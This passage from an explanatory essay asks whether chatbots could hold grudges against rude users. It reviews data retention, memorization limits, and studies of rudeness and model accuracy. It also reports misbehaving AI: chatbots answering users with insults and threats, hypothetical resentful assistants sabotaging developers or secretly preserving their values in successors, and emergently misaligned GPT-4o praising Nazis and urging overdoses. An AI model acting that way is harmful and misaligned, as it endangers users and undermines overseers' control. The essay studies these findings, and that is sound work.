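Opting out doesn't prevent all storage or use of chats. Even with Keep Activity off, Google stores chats for 72 hours and still uses them to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. Its settings also don't control whether it processes chats to create anonymized data. Anthropic says it may keep content that its trust and safety systems have flagged. King and colleagues point out that deleting a chat doesn't remove its effect from a model already trained on it.

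Retaliation against Tom would depend largely on whether the stored text can still be traced to him. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. It keeps these copies for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals, because it can no longer tell whose they are. Tom therefore can't delete such a copy, but a system that read it would find no account name linking it to him.

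Disconnecting the account doesn't remove what Tom put in the text, including part of a job application that may name his employers. King and colleagues found only one company, Microsoft, that said it removes names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them. OpenAI and Anthropic said only that they may de-identify personal data. King and colleagues also recount that contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received.

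A chat can also enter the training process when a user rates an answer. If a user who has turned Keep Activity off sends feedback on an answer, Google collects that user's last 24 hours of chats with its chatbot. Trained staff review the feedback, and Google may keep the conversation for up to three years and use it to develop its models. According to King and colleagues, Anthropic's policies also name user feedback as a source of training data. People angry enough to insult a chatbot may also be more likely to press the thumbs-down button, in which case reviewers would see rude chats more often than calm ones.

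But Google says the reviewers assess whether the chatbot's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A reviewer who opened Tom's chat would judge whether the corrected sentence was good. Training on the result would teach the model how to answer a message like Tom's. Google describes no step in which anyone rates the user.

### What one chat does to the weights

Suppose that Tom's chat gets through all this and ends up in the data for pretraining. The training procedure adjusts the weights after each batch of texts. In its basic form, one such step is

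W_new = W − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇L(xᵢ; W)

Here B is the number of texts in the batch, and L(xᵢ; W) is the model's error on text i, which is large when the model gave the actual next tokens a low probability. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The small number η sets the size of the step.

Tom's chat supplies one term of the sum. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used batches of 2,048 texts in its experiments. In a batch of that size, Tom's chat contributes one part in 2,048 to the average for that step. The next step changes the same weights again, using only other texts.

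The chat is also a tiny share of the whole. If it runs to 2,000 tokens and the training corpus contains 10 trillion, its share is

2,000 / 10,000,000,000,000 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 2 parts in 10 billion. If the corpus were as long as the Earth's equator, Tom's chat would take up 8 millimetres of it. The insult itself, at about four tokens, would be thinner than a hair.

A model might remember a chat even if the chat made up only a small share of its training data, much as people can remember a single sentence from years of reading. This depends on how much information the model's weights can hold.

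### How much a model can memorize

Morris and colleagues measured this by training small models on random tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts from which a model could work out what comes next, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have stored it. A set of N sequences, each containing S tokens drawn from a vocabulary of V, holds N · S · log₂V bits of information. With their vocabulary of 2,048, that is 11 bits per token. The amount a model has stored is this total minus the number of bits someone with access to the model would still need to write the text down:

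stored bits = N · S · log₂V − Σ (−log₂ P(token))

As a model was trained on more random text, the number of bits it memorized rose and then levelled off at a maximum of about 3.6 for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). Storing each parameter at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra disk space did not let the model memorize more.

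Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this result with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, measured with made-up facts, and uses a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, models trained on random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The capacity evidently depends on the type of model, the task and the training.

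The disagreement hardly matters for Tom's chat. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits. If these were divided equally among the training tokens, each token would get about 0.002 bits, and a chat of 2,000 tokens would get just under 4 bits. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the chat would get less than one bit.

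Four bits are enough to pick out one possibility from sixteen. Even at one bit per token, reproducing the chat word for word would take 2,000 bits. The equal share is also too high, because it assumes that the model uses all its capacity to store particular texts. Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset exceeds a model's capacity, the model stores less about individual texts and relies more on patterns that many of them share. A model may learn from chats like Tom's that people sometimes insult chatbots, and this could influence its behaviour, but it wouldn't need to store the fact that Tom was one of them.

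The same calculation is less reassuring for larger models. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, would have about 480 bits for a chat of that length, which is less than a quarter of 2,000 but no longer negligible. This estimate is a long extrapolation, since the models trained on random tokens had at most 20 million parameters.

Morris and colleagues also tested models on real text from the web, after removing duplicates. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with the exact words. Models trained on very small sets could complete every passage. As the sets grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the models had never seen, so a correct completion then showed only that the words were easy to guess.

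They then tried the easier task of telling from a model's prediction error whether a passage had been in its training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and a small training set, the test scored 0.96. With about nine times as much data, the score dropped to 0.55. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve to such results and concluded that the test should fail for the average text in today's language models, which are trained on at least a hundred tokens per parameter. If the standard method can't establish whether Tom's chat was in the training data, there is little reason to think that the model can recall his insult, though a better test might find a trace that this one misses.

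### Rare and repeated text

These results describe average texts, but some texts are far from average. Morris and colleagues found that the passages best memorized by a model trained mostly on English tended to contain rare words. Seventeen of the top twenty included text in another language, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full after seeing only its first token. Patterns from English text help little in predicting Japanese, so the model can reduce its error only by storing the passage itself.

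Many people have probably typed something like "You useless machine", and a model trained on English can predict the phrase without having stored any particular instance of it. The distinctive parts of Tom's chat are in his job application, such as an unusual surname or the name of a small firm. If any trace of the chat did survive in the weights, it would more likely be of those details than of the insult.

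A model is also more likely to memorize text that is repeated in training, because each repetition pushes the weights in the same direction. The capacity figures themselves depend on repetition. At a batch size of 2,048 and a million training steps, a model trained on 8 million random sequences processes each one about 250 times. One of the small models that Morris and colleagues trained on a set of this size had still filled little more than half of its capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

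A private chat isn't repeated in this way, but a public one might be. King and colleagues note that OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared through a link, until a public backlash led it to remove the feature. If Tom shared his exchange as a joke and hundreds of websites copied it, a model could memorize it the way it memorizes facts about people who are often in the news.

A chat may also have more influence if the company uses it for post-training, where the datasets are much smaller. If a post-training dataset had a billion tokens, for example, a 2,000-token chat would make up 2 parts in a million, ten thousand times its share of the pretraining corpus. In the policies that King and colleagues read, companies don't explain which chats they select or how they process them before training, so outsiders can't estimate this risk accurately. But hundreds of millions of people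 use ChatGPT alone, so the chance that a small dataset includes any particular conversation must be low.

### Old logs and a later reader

A chatbot conversation can be kept in a model's weights or in a company's files, and the popular image of an AI that remembers who was rude conflates the two. A model is very unlikely to retain a private chat in its weights, but the company's copy is exact and may last for eighteen months, five years or indefinitely. Even a later model that wasn't trained on that copy could read the user's words in its context window, like any other document, if someone gave it access to the files.

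A language model can easily check old chats for rudeness, and Anthropic has already used one to label chats by tone for the study by Shao and colleagues, which worked only with group totals. To find Tom, a system would have to apply similar labels to files still linked to names, either with a company's permission or by breaking in.

A future AI would also have to get the files before the company deleted them. If Tom regrets the insult, deleting the chat and any saved note about it will do more to remove the record than being polite from now on, which leaves the old text in place.

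## Experiments on how models respond to rudeness and threats

Within a single chat, the model still has a user's insult in its context window when it writes the next answer, so researchers can test separately whether rudeness changes how the model treats the user. They give a model the same task with polite or hostile words around it and check whether the answers get worse, ruder or shorter.

Chat logs can't show whether rudeness leads to worse answers, because the bad answers might have caused the rudeness. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examines 1.5 million user messages and finds that insults and threats build up over a session, which suggests that people are losing patience.

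### Rude questions and right answers

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, tested models on multiple-choice exam questions using prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. The English test had 5,700 questions with four options each, so guessing would get about 25 percent right. Meta's Llama 2 scored 55.1 percent with the most polite prompt and 28.4 percent with the rudest. GPT-3.5 fell from 60.0 to 51.9 percent, while GPT-4 hardly changed, going from 75.8 to 76.5 percent.

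Llama still scored 51.3 percent at the second-rudest level, so nearly all of the loss came from the rudest prompt, which included the words "Answer this question you scumbag!" In a separate test of social bias, Yin and colleagues found that Llama tended to refuse to answer at the rudest level and explained its refusals at length. It may also have refused exam questions, rather than trying less hard for a rude user, and a refusal would usually count as a wrong answer. A model that is right 51 percent of the time when it answers would score 28 percent if it refused about 45 percent of the questions.

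Yin and colleagues also tested the base model for this version of Llama. Its score fell only from 54.7 to 51.2 percent, so most of the sensitivity to rudeness came from post-training. If that sensitivity were resentment learned from human writing during pretraining, the base model's score should have fallen further.

Other results had little to do with respect. GPT-3.5 did poorly on the Chinese exam with the most polite prompt. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be because Chinese exam questions don't normally include polite phrases. On the Japanese exam, the model did best with the second-rudest prompt.

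Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that GPT-4o answered more accurately when prompted rudely. They gave it fifty questions with phrases ranging from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Its average accuracy over ten runs was 80.8 percent with very polite phrases and 84.8 percent with very rude ones.

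With fifty questions, a gap of four percentage points is two questions. The gap was highly statistically significant, but the tests compared ten runs of the same fifty questions. They show that GPT-4o did slightly better on these questions with these insults, but not that it would on others. If two answers had changed for some reason unrelated to rudeness, both would have changed in the same direction half the time.

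The pattern disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test in February 2026 for a follow-up paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026). GPT-4o scored 82.2 percent with very polite phrases, 82.6 percent with very rude ones, and 80.4 percent, its lowest score, with no added phrase.

The follow-up also used 570 questions from MMLU, a standard test of language models across 57 subjects. This time the phrases included extreme flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

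| | Flattery | Very polite | No added phrase | Very rude | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by eleven points, a large effect, but slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Flash Lite did worse after flattery than after death threats, which is hard to explain as hurt feelings. The flattering and threatening phrases were longer than most of the others, and any irrelevant text might distract a small model. The experiment didn't include a neutral phrase of the same length to test this.

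Dobariya and Kumar offer a different explanation, which they call speculative. They conjecture that a prompt's tone changes how much reasoning a model does before answering, and that GPT-5-nano uses part of its reasoning to check whether hostile text breaks its rules. Response times for Flash Lite varied by as much as 40 percent between tones, which fits this idea but doesn't confirm it.

Repeated testing shows how easily a small set of questions can mislead. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 PhD-level science questions to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They asked each question a hundred times with "Please answer the following question" and a hundred times with "I order you to answer the following question." GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one wording on one question, and 63 points more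 often with the other wording on another.

Over the whole set, these differences nearly cancelled out. When Meincke and colleagues counted the questions that a model got right in more than half of its attempts, "Please" scored 6.6 points higher than "I order you" for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o, "I order you" scored 4 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone testing only fifty of the questions could conclude that courtesy helps or that it hurts, depending on which fifty they happened to choose.

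The same team tested threats and offers of a tip in *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025) and again found no significant effect on overall performance, though results on individual questions varied.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 1,446 questions from six subjects. Very rude phrases lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was largely unaffected. Most of the effects were no longer significant when Cai and colleagues pooled the results across subjects. They think the size and range of the question sets help explain why earlier studies disagreed.

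The insults also differed between studies. "Scumbag" may make a model refuse where "poor creature" doesn't, so two experiments with "very rude" prompts may be testing different things. A company can also update a model without changing its name, which might be why GPT-4o behaved differently in the two tests by Dobariya and Kumar.

These experiments do not show the pattern expected if models resented rudeness, which is accuracy that drops in most models and keeps dropping as the language gets harsher. But they mostly used cheap or older models, so they are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 respond to threats.

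### Rudeness earlier in the conversation

All these experiments put the insult next to the question, so they don't test whether a model holds a grudge. If Tom insults the model while asking for help with one sentence, then asks politely for help with another, a model with a grudge should still help him less with the second.

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested how five models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, respond to prompts with tones ranging from friendly to condescending. They wrote 500 prompts each in English, Hindi and Spanish, which together form the PLUM corpus. Each model received each prompt three times: with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after an impolite one. This produced 22,500 answers.

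Software then scored each answer on eight measures, such as grammar, readability and freedom from toxic language. The overall score was their average,

Q = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / 8

where each measure is meant to run from 0 to 1. None of the eight checks whether the answer is true.

In English, answers scored 0.030 higher after a polite conversation than after an impolite one, a statistically significant difference. This seems to reflect slightly better scores after politeness rather than worse scores after rudeness, since the five models' published scores average 0.594 after impolite messages and 0.595 with no earlier messages.

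Even the benefit of courtesy may come partly from the scoring. One of the eight measures is how closely the answer resembles the user's previous questions, so changing those questions can change the score of an equally good answer. A gain of 0.24 on that measure alone would be enough to produce an average gain of 0.030.

Mehta and colleagues also describe "conversational inertia", in which later politeness does little to repair a conversation that began rudely. If so, politeness in the current prompt should make less difference after a rude conversation than after a polite one. Their test found no evidence of this interaction in English (p = 0.954), but with only five models in each condition, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

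In Spanish, the tone of the current prompt had a significant effect, but the history did not. Mocking prompts like "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works?" scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones, more than twice the English effect. In Hindi, neither tone nor history had a significant effect.

### Less effort

An insulted person may still help, but with less care. A model could similarly write shorter answers, leave things out or reason less before replying.

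Studies disagree on how rudeness affects the length of answers. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) simulated 18,000 conversations in which one language model played a cook asking for help and another played the assistant. Impolite cooks got wordy answers, with up to 48 percent fewer pieces of information per watt-hour than polite cooks got. By contrast, Mehta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT gave shorter and less positive answers to impolite prompts.

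When Yin and colleagues tested summarizing, the summaries got shorter as the prompts became less polite, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote longer ones again at the rudest level in English. The accuracy of the summaries hardly changed. The researchers suggest that rude language in the training text often belongs to heated arguments, which run long, and that the models reproduce this pattern. A long reply to an insult may therefore reflect how people argue more than how much effort the model is making.

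The length of a reply alone is a poor measure of effort, because a short reply may be a good one. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers could measure the amount of reasoning and the number of mistakes together. If a model reasoned less and made more mistakes on hard problems when the user was hostile, that would be better evidence of lower effort than a short reply.

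### Hostility answered with hostility

Models can become abusive themselves. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) fed ChatGPT 4.0 real disputes between people, one turn at a time. According to Euronews (2026), the model's replies became more hostile as the disputes went on and eventually included insults, swearing and a threat to key someone's car. Microsoft's Bing chatbot also threatened users in 2023, though not in an experiment.

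Tantucci and Culpeper attribute the hostility to a conflict between two results of training. Companies train a chatbot to avoid being rude, but the model has also learned to imitate human conversation, in which people tend to return both courtesy and insults. In a long quarrel, this imitation can override the training against rudeness.

A press article from Lancaster University, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, goes further and says that AI systems can "learn to seek revenge". The experiment doesn't support that in the sense that matters for precautionary politeness, because the model's weights didn't change during the dispute, so it learned nothing that could carry over to another chat. The model also had no way to key a car, and its threat to do so makes sense as the next line in a human argument.

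A model can also imitate toxic language when nobody has insulted it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, in a sample of highly toxic replies, the kind of toxicity in the prompt often carries over. For example, a crude sexual joke about a man led to more crude sexual language. Retaliation wouldn't explain that reply, since the joke was about a third person. The sample was picked arbitrarily from the worst outputs, so it can't be used to estimate how common this is. The tone might also spread because hostile text activates internal features that researchers have linked to hostile personas.

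Arguments between models don't always escalate. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) describes 3,110 arguments over Bengali slurs, each sixteen turns long, in which one model played the aggressor and another the victim. Escalation averaged 1.04 on a five-point scale, and fewer than 1 percent of the arguments ended without a resolution. The aggressor was the first to make peace in 87 percent of cases, and the victim in the other 13 percent.

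The victims' reluctance to make peace came with a role the experiment had assigned them, though it could look like resentment. Tom's insult also puts the model in the role of victim, so it may be slower to make peace than a model that believes it started the quarrel. In these arguments, however, models that were slow to make peace rarely became more hostile.

### Retaliation in games

Games let researchers study what a model does to another player as well as what it says. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play the prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. After the other player defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even when that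 player went back to cooperating.

This is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to a grudge, because GPT-4's choices cost a particular player points in response to something that player had done. But it is also a well-known strategy, called grim trigger, which people use in game theory without assuming that anybody is angry. Suppose two cooperating players get 3 points each, two defecting players get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Grim trigger keeps a selfish opponent honest if

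3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

where δ is the probability that there will be another round. The left side is what the opponent can expect from cooperating throughout. The right side is what it can expect from defecting once, for 5 points, and getting 1 point in every later round. The condition holds when δ is at least one half.

GPT-4's unforgiving behaviour would also have earned it more points. Against someone who defects once and then always cooperates, a player gets 5 points per round by continuing to defect and 3 by forgiving. GPT-4's choices could therefore come from resentment, self-interest or copying the many texts that discuss this game.

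Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose differently when they told it more about the other player or asked it to predict that player's next move before choosing its own. This favours the strategic explanation, since a strategic player would respond to such information. It doesn't rule out resentment, because a resentful person might also respond if the information made the other player's defection look like an accident.

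A better test would let the model, in the last round, give up one point to take three from the other player. A purely strategic player would refuse, because there are no later rounds in which the punishment could benefit it. If the model accepted, and did so more often against players who had defected, strategy alone would not explain its choice. The model might still be imitating people, since people in similar experiments accept losses to punish others.

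### Telling a grudge from something else

Here, a grudge means a tendency to treat someone worse because of something they did earlier. Other explanations for a hostile or careless answer predict different behaviour, so researchers can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of tone | Hostile text has a similar effect even when it isn't about the model | Replace the insult with a quarrel between strangers |
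| Distraction | Any irrelevant text lowers accuracy | Add harmless text of the same length |
| Trained refusal | The model declines openly to answer | Count refusals separately from mistakes |
| Lower effort | The model reasons less and makes more mistakes on hard tasks | Measure reasoning and accuracy together |
| Strategic reply | The response depends on what the model can gain | Make punishment costly in the last round |
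| Grudge | One person gets worse treatment than others, even after the tone improves | Let two people use the same chat |

Lower effort after rudeness could itself be part of a grudge. To find out, researchers would need to test whether the model's effort drops for everyone in the conversation or only for the person who was rude.

Suppose that Tom and a colleague, Ana, share a chat. Tom insults the model several times, and Ana doesn't. Both then ask equally hard questions in equally polite words. The researcher measures the accuracy q of the answers, and repeats the experiment with a neutral conversation in place of the insults. The size of the grudge is

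D = (q_Ana − q_Tom) after insults − (q_Ana − q_Tom) after neutral conversation

Both people's questions come after the same text, so distraction should lower accuracy for both and leave D near zero. A clearly positive D would mean that the model was giving Tom worse answers because of what he had said. Researchers would have to swap the names in half the trials, in case the model does better with one of them.

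The accuracy studies described above gave each model one question at a time from one user, so none of them could measure D. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) is more suitable in one respect, because its test runs for five turns, in English and Chinese. The user repeatedly abuses the model while asking for legitimate help with coding, facts, planning or writing. Because the task stays harmless, a model that stops helping is not refusing a dangerous request. But the test would still need a second person in the chat to compare how a model treats a rude user and a bystander.

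### Leaving the conversation

The same study points out that an assistant can respond to abuse in several ways that sound equally firm. It can object and keep helping, stop for now but leave the user a way to resume, or declare the conversation over.

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. Its announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, describes this as a last resort in extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour, after the model has tried several times to redirect the conversation. The models may also end a chat if the user asks, but Anthropic told them not to end one when someone might be at risk of hurting themselves or others.

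Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case its models have some kind of welfare, though it says it is highly uncertain whether they do. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, it tested the model's preferences and behaviour. The model consistently avoided harmful tasks, showed what Anthropic called apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could.

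The examples in the announcement include requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would help someone carry out mass violence. A person can make such requests politely. The tests therefore give little reason to think the model would leave because of rudeness alone, and Tom's single insult would be far below the threshold.

Ending a chat also differs from retaliating because it does nothing to the user outside that chat. When Claude ended a conversation, the user could no longer send messages in it, but could immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message to continue from there. The user's other conversations were unaffected.

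The difference between stopping help and retaliating is less clear when someone depends on the service. If an assistant refused to give Tom his finished application an hour before the deadline because he had been rude, that would harm him and count as retaliation, even though the assistant had only stopped helping. A ban from every chatbot would be worse. The feature Anthropic announced would do neither, since Tom could paste his draft into a new chat and carry on.

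### What a new chat removes

Opening a new chat normally ends all of these effects, because the hostile text is no longer in the model's context window. The accuracy experiments rely on this, since researchers send polite and rude versions of a question to the same model in separate calls. If the insults carried over between calls, they would also affect the results for the polite versions.

One result in the follow-up by Dobariya and Kumar supports the assumption that the model does not remember earlier prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite received 570 threatening prompts in each of its ten runs on the MMLU questions, yet its answers were effectively identical from run to run. The researchers had seen the same thing with the fifty-question set, even when they mixed the tones together, and suggested that the model "maintains its state". But a model that remembered being threatened would be more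 likely to change its answers than to repeat them. A simpler explanation is that the model picked the most probable token almost every time, which gives the same answers without any memory.

The effects of rudeness could return if saved memory or a search of old chats puts the hostile text back into the model's context window. The model might then copy the tone, ignore it or answer slightly worse. These experiments tested insults in the current conversation, so they can't show how a model would respond to an insult from months ago, especially if the user has been polite ever since.

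## Experiments on how training text shapes a model's attitude to people

Opening a new chat clears Tom's insult from the context window, but every model starts with tendencies learned from its training text. If that text contains many scenes of machines taking revenge on people who abuse them, a later model might be hostile to people from its first conversation, even with nothing stored about Tom. This hostile disposition, called learned resentment, would supply both the attitude link and the inheritance link.

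Learned resentment requires four conditions:

- Depiction: the training text shows AI systems suffering mistreatment or taking revenge.
- Identification: the model applies that role to itself.
- Generalization: the tendency extends to situations that the text didn't describe.
- Survival: the tendency is still there after post-training.

The depiction condition is easy to satisfy, because fiction has many stories about mistreated machines and chat logs contain real abuse. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* estimates that users mistreated the assistant in 0.9 percent of their messages in a large set of English chats from 2023. That figure includes both insults and attempts to make the assistant break its rules. The chats came from a site where people test and compare chatbots, so the rate elsewhere may differ.

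Even if all four conditions held, the model would be hostile to people in general, and would treat Tom and his polite colleague Ana equally badly. To single Tom out, it would also need a record of what he said and a tendency to punish people who had been rude.

### The model as a character

In the persona account of Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines one of the characters a model learned in pretraining. On this account, training the model to give a particular answer to a message should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way.

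A model can also take on a role it has only read about, as the identification condition requires. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues recount, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The training included no examples of German answers, but the model answered in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin.

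Marks and colleagues report a similar result for fiction about AI. They gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about hiding its secret goal and let the model finish it. The model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, so the model probably learned it from texts about rogue AI.

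A model could pick up resentment in the same way. Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant may see itself as deserving moral consideration because it is modelled on humans. If the Assistant also believes that humans have mistreated it, for instance by making it do menial work it never agreed to, the model may portray the Assistant as resentful, and the Assistant might then sabotage its developer out of revenge.

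Nobody has shown that this prediction comes true. Marks and colleagues report that, in their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't express resentment towards Anthropic, although it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product. The resentment they describe is also aimed at the developer or humanity, rather than at particular users who were rude.

Tom's own chat might even have the opposite effect. One way to think about it, which Marks and colleagues discuss but consider somewhat too strong, is that training examples work like evidence about the Assistant's character:

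odds of resentment after = odds before × P(answer | resentful) / P(answer | patient)

Tom insulted the model, and it gave him a corrected sentence. If a resentful character would give that answer half as often as a patient one, training on the chat should halve the odds that the Assistant is resentful. In practice the shift would be tiny, because one chat has little influence on the weights.

The formula also shows how this could go wrong. A character that hides its resentment would give Tom the same polite answer as a patient one, so the ratio would be one and training on the chat wouldn't change the odds between them. Marks and colleagues similarly worry that a model trained to deny having feelings might conclude that the Assistant has them and is lying. The most harmful chats to train on would be those in which the assistant retaliates, such as the one where ChatGPT threatened to key someone's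 car.

### Training on text about bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in how much text about AI their training included. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a stage before post-training that adds higher-quality text.

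The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data. Other models trained on the ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, from news articles to science fiction, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text, except in versions where the researchers added them only near the end of training.

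The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it share the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own values. An AI that chose the second option in real life could pass on a grudge, so this question is directly relevant to the inheritance link.

The researchers drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and wrote the extra documents to match them. The table gives the percentage of bad choices on these questions when the prompt told the model it was an AI.

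| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Bad AI added in midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| Bad AI added at the very end only | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |

The first column supports the identification condition, since models behaved more like the AI systems in their training text, in both directions. The drop from 45 to 31 percent after filtering suggests that ordinary writing about AI already has some effect, although a model trained on little text about AI may also be worse at interpreting the questions.

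The evidence on generalization is mixed. Tice and colleagues also used 1,503 questions from textbooks, for which they wrote no matching documents. The rate of bad choices on these questions stayed at 40 percent when they added documents about bad AI throughout training, but rose to 68 percent when they added them only at the very end.

Whether the effect lasted through post-training also depended on when the documents were added. After post-training, the model trained on documents about bad AI throughout made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but they have no firm explanation. The models given the documents only at the very end remained 6 to 11 percentage points worse than the ordinary model, depending on the instructions in the prompt.

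Marks and colleagues cite this study as finding that descriptions of malign AI lead to more malign behaviour after post-training, but that is true only of documents added late in training. Films, novels and jokes about vengeful machines are spread across the web, so their effect probably resembles that of documents added throughout training. Developers choose the text for the last stages much more carefully.

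The study also included a personality test. In one question, a person asks the AI whether it is okay to destroy someone's business in revenge, and two of the four answers recommend harm. Post-training removed most of the differences between models on this test. Some models still scored higher on psychopathy, but Tice and colleagues call those results inconclusive.

These results all come from small models that chose between ready-made options, with one training run per condition and simpler post-training than commercial chatbots receive. The topics listed in the paper include deception, self-preservation and seeking power, but not revenge on users, so the study is only indirect evidence about learned resentment. No direct replication seems to have appeared yet.

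### Narrow training with broad effects

The strongest support for the generalization condition comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a small set of narrow bad examples changes a model's general behavior. In 2025 Betley, Evans and colleagues collected 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests were ordinary, such as asking for a function that copies a file, and the data didn't explicitly label the code as insecure (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

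The researchers trained GPT-4o further on these examples. It learned to write insecure code, as expected. According to Futurism, it also praised Nazis, encouraged users to overdose and advocated the enslavement of humans by AI. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, wrote, "We cannot fully explain it."

According to the persona account, this happens because someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such answers makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. In later experiments, researchers used the same flawed code but changed the users' messages to ask for it. The Assistant was then just following instructions when it wrote the code, and the model did not become broadly misaligned.

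According to Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The feature is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This suggests that training on the insecure code brought out a type of character the model had already learned in pretraining.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour appears far more on some test questions than on others. They could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity on the same questions before the narrow training, which also suggests that the training builds on existing tendencies.

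Pretraining may affect how far the misbehaviour spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled all the pretraining data. A larger share of bad examples in pretraining made little difference when the bad behaviour was easy to learn, but raised a measure of spread from about 0.20 to 0.37 when it was hard to learn. Scenes of revenge in pretraining might therefore do little on their own but make a model more susceptible to bad examples later.

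In the insecure-code experiment the assistant behaved badly, while in Tom's chat the user did. Emergent misalignment shows that training on a few thousand examples of an assistant retaliating could make a model hostile well beyond quarrels, but not that training on examples of users being rude to a patient assistant would.

Post-training may remove hostility in some settings but not others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models became misaligned under realistic training conditions. Standard post-training made them behave safely in chats, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where a model acts by itself using software tools. Behavior in these tasks matters more than behavior in chats to someone worried about a future takeover.

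### Blackmail and science fiction

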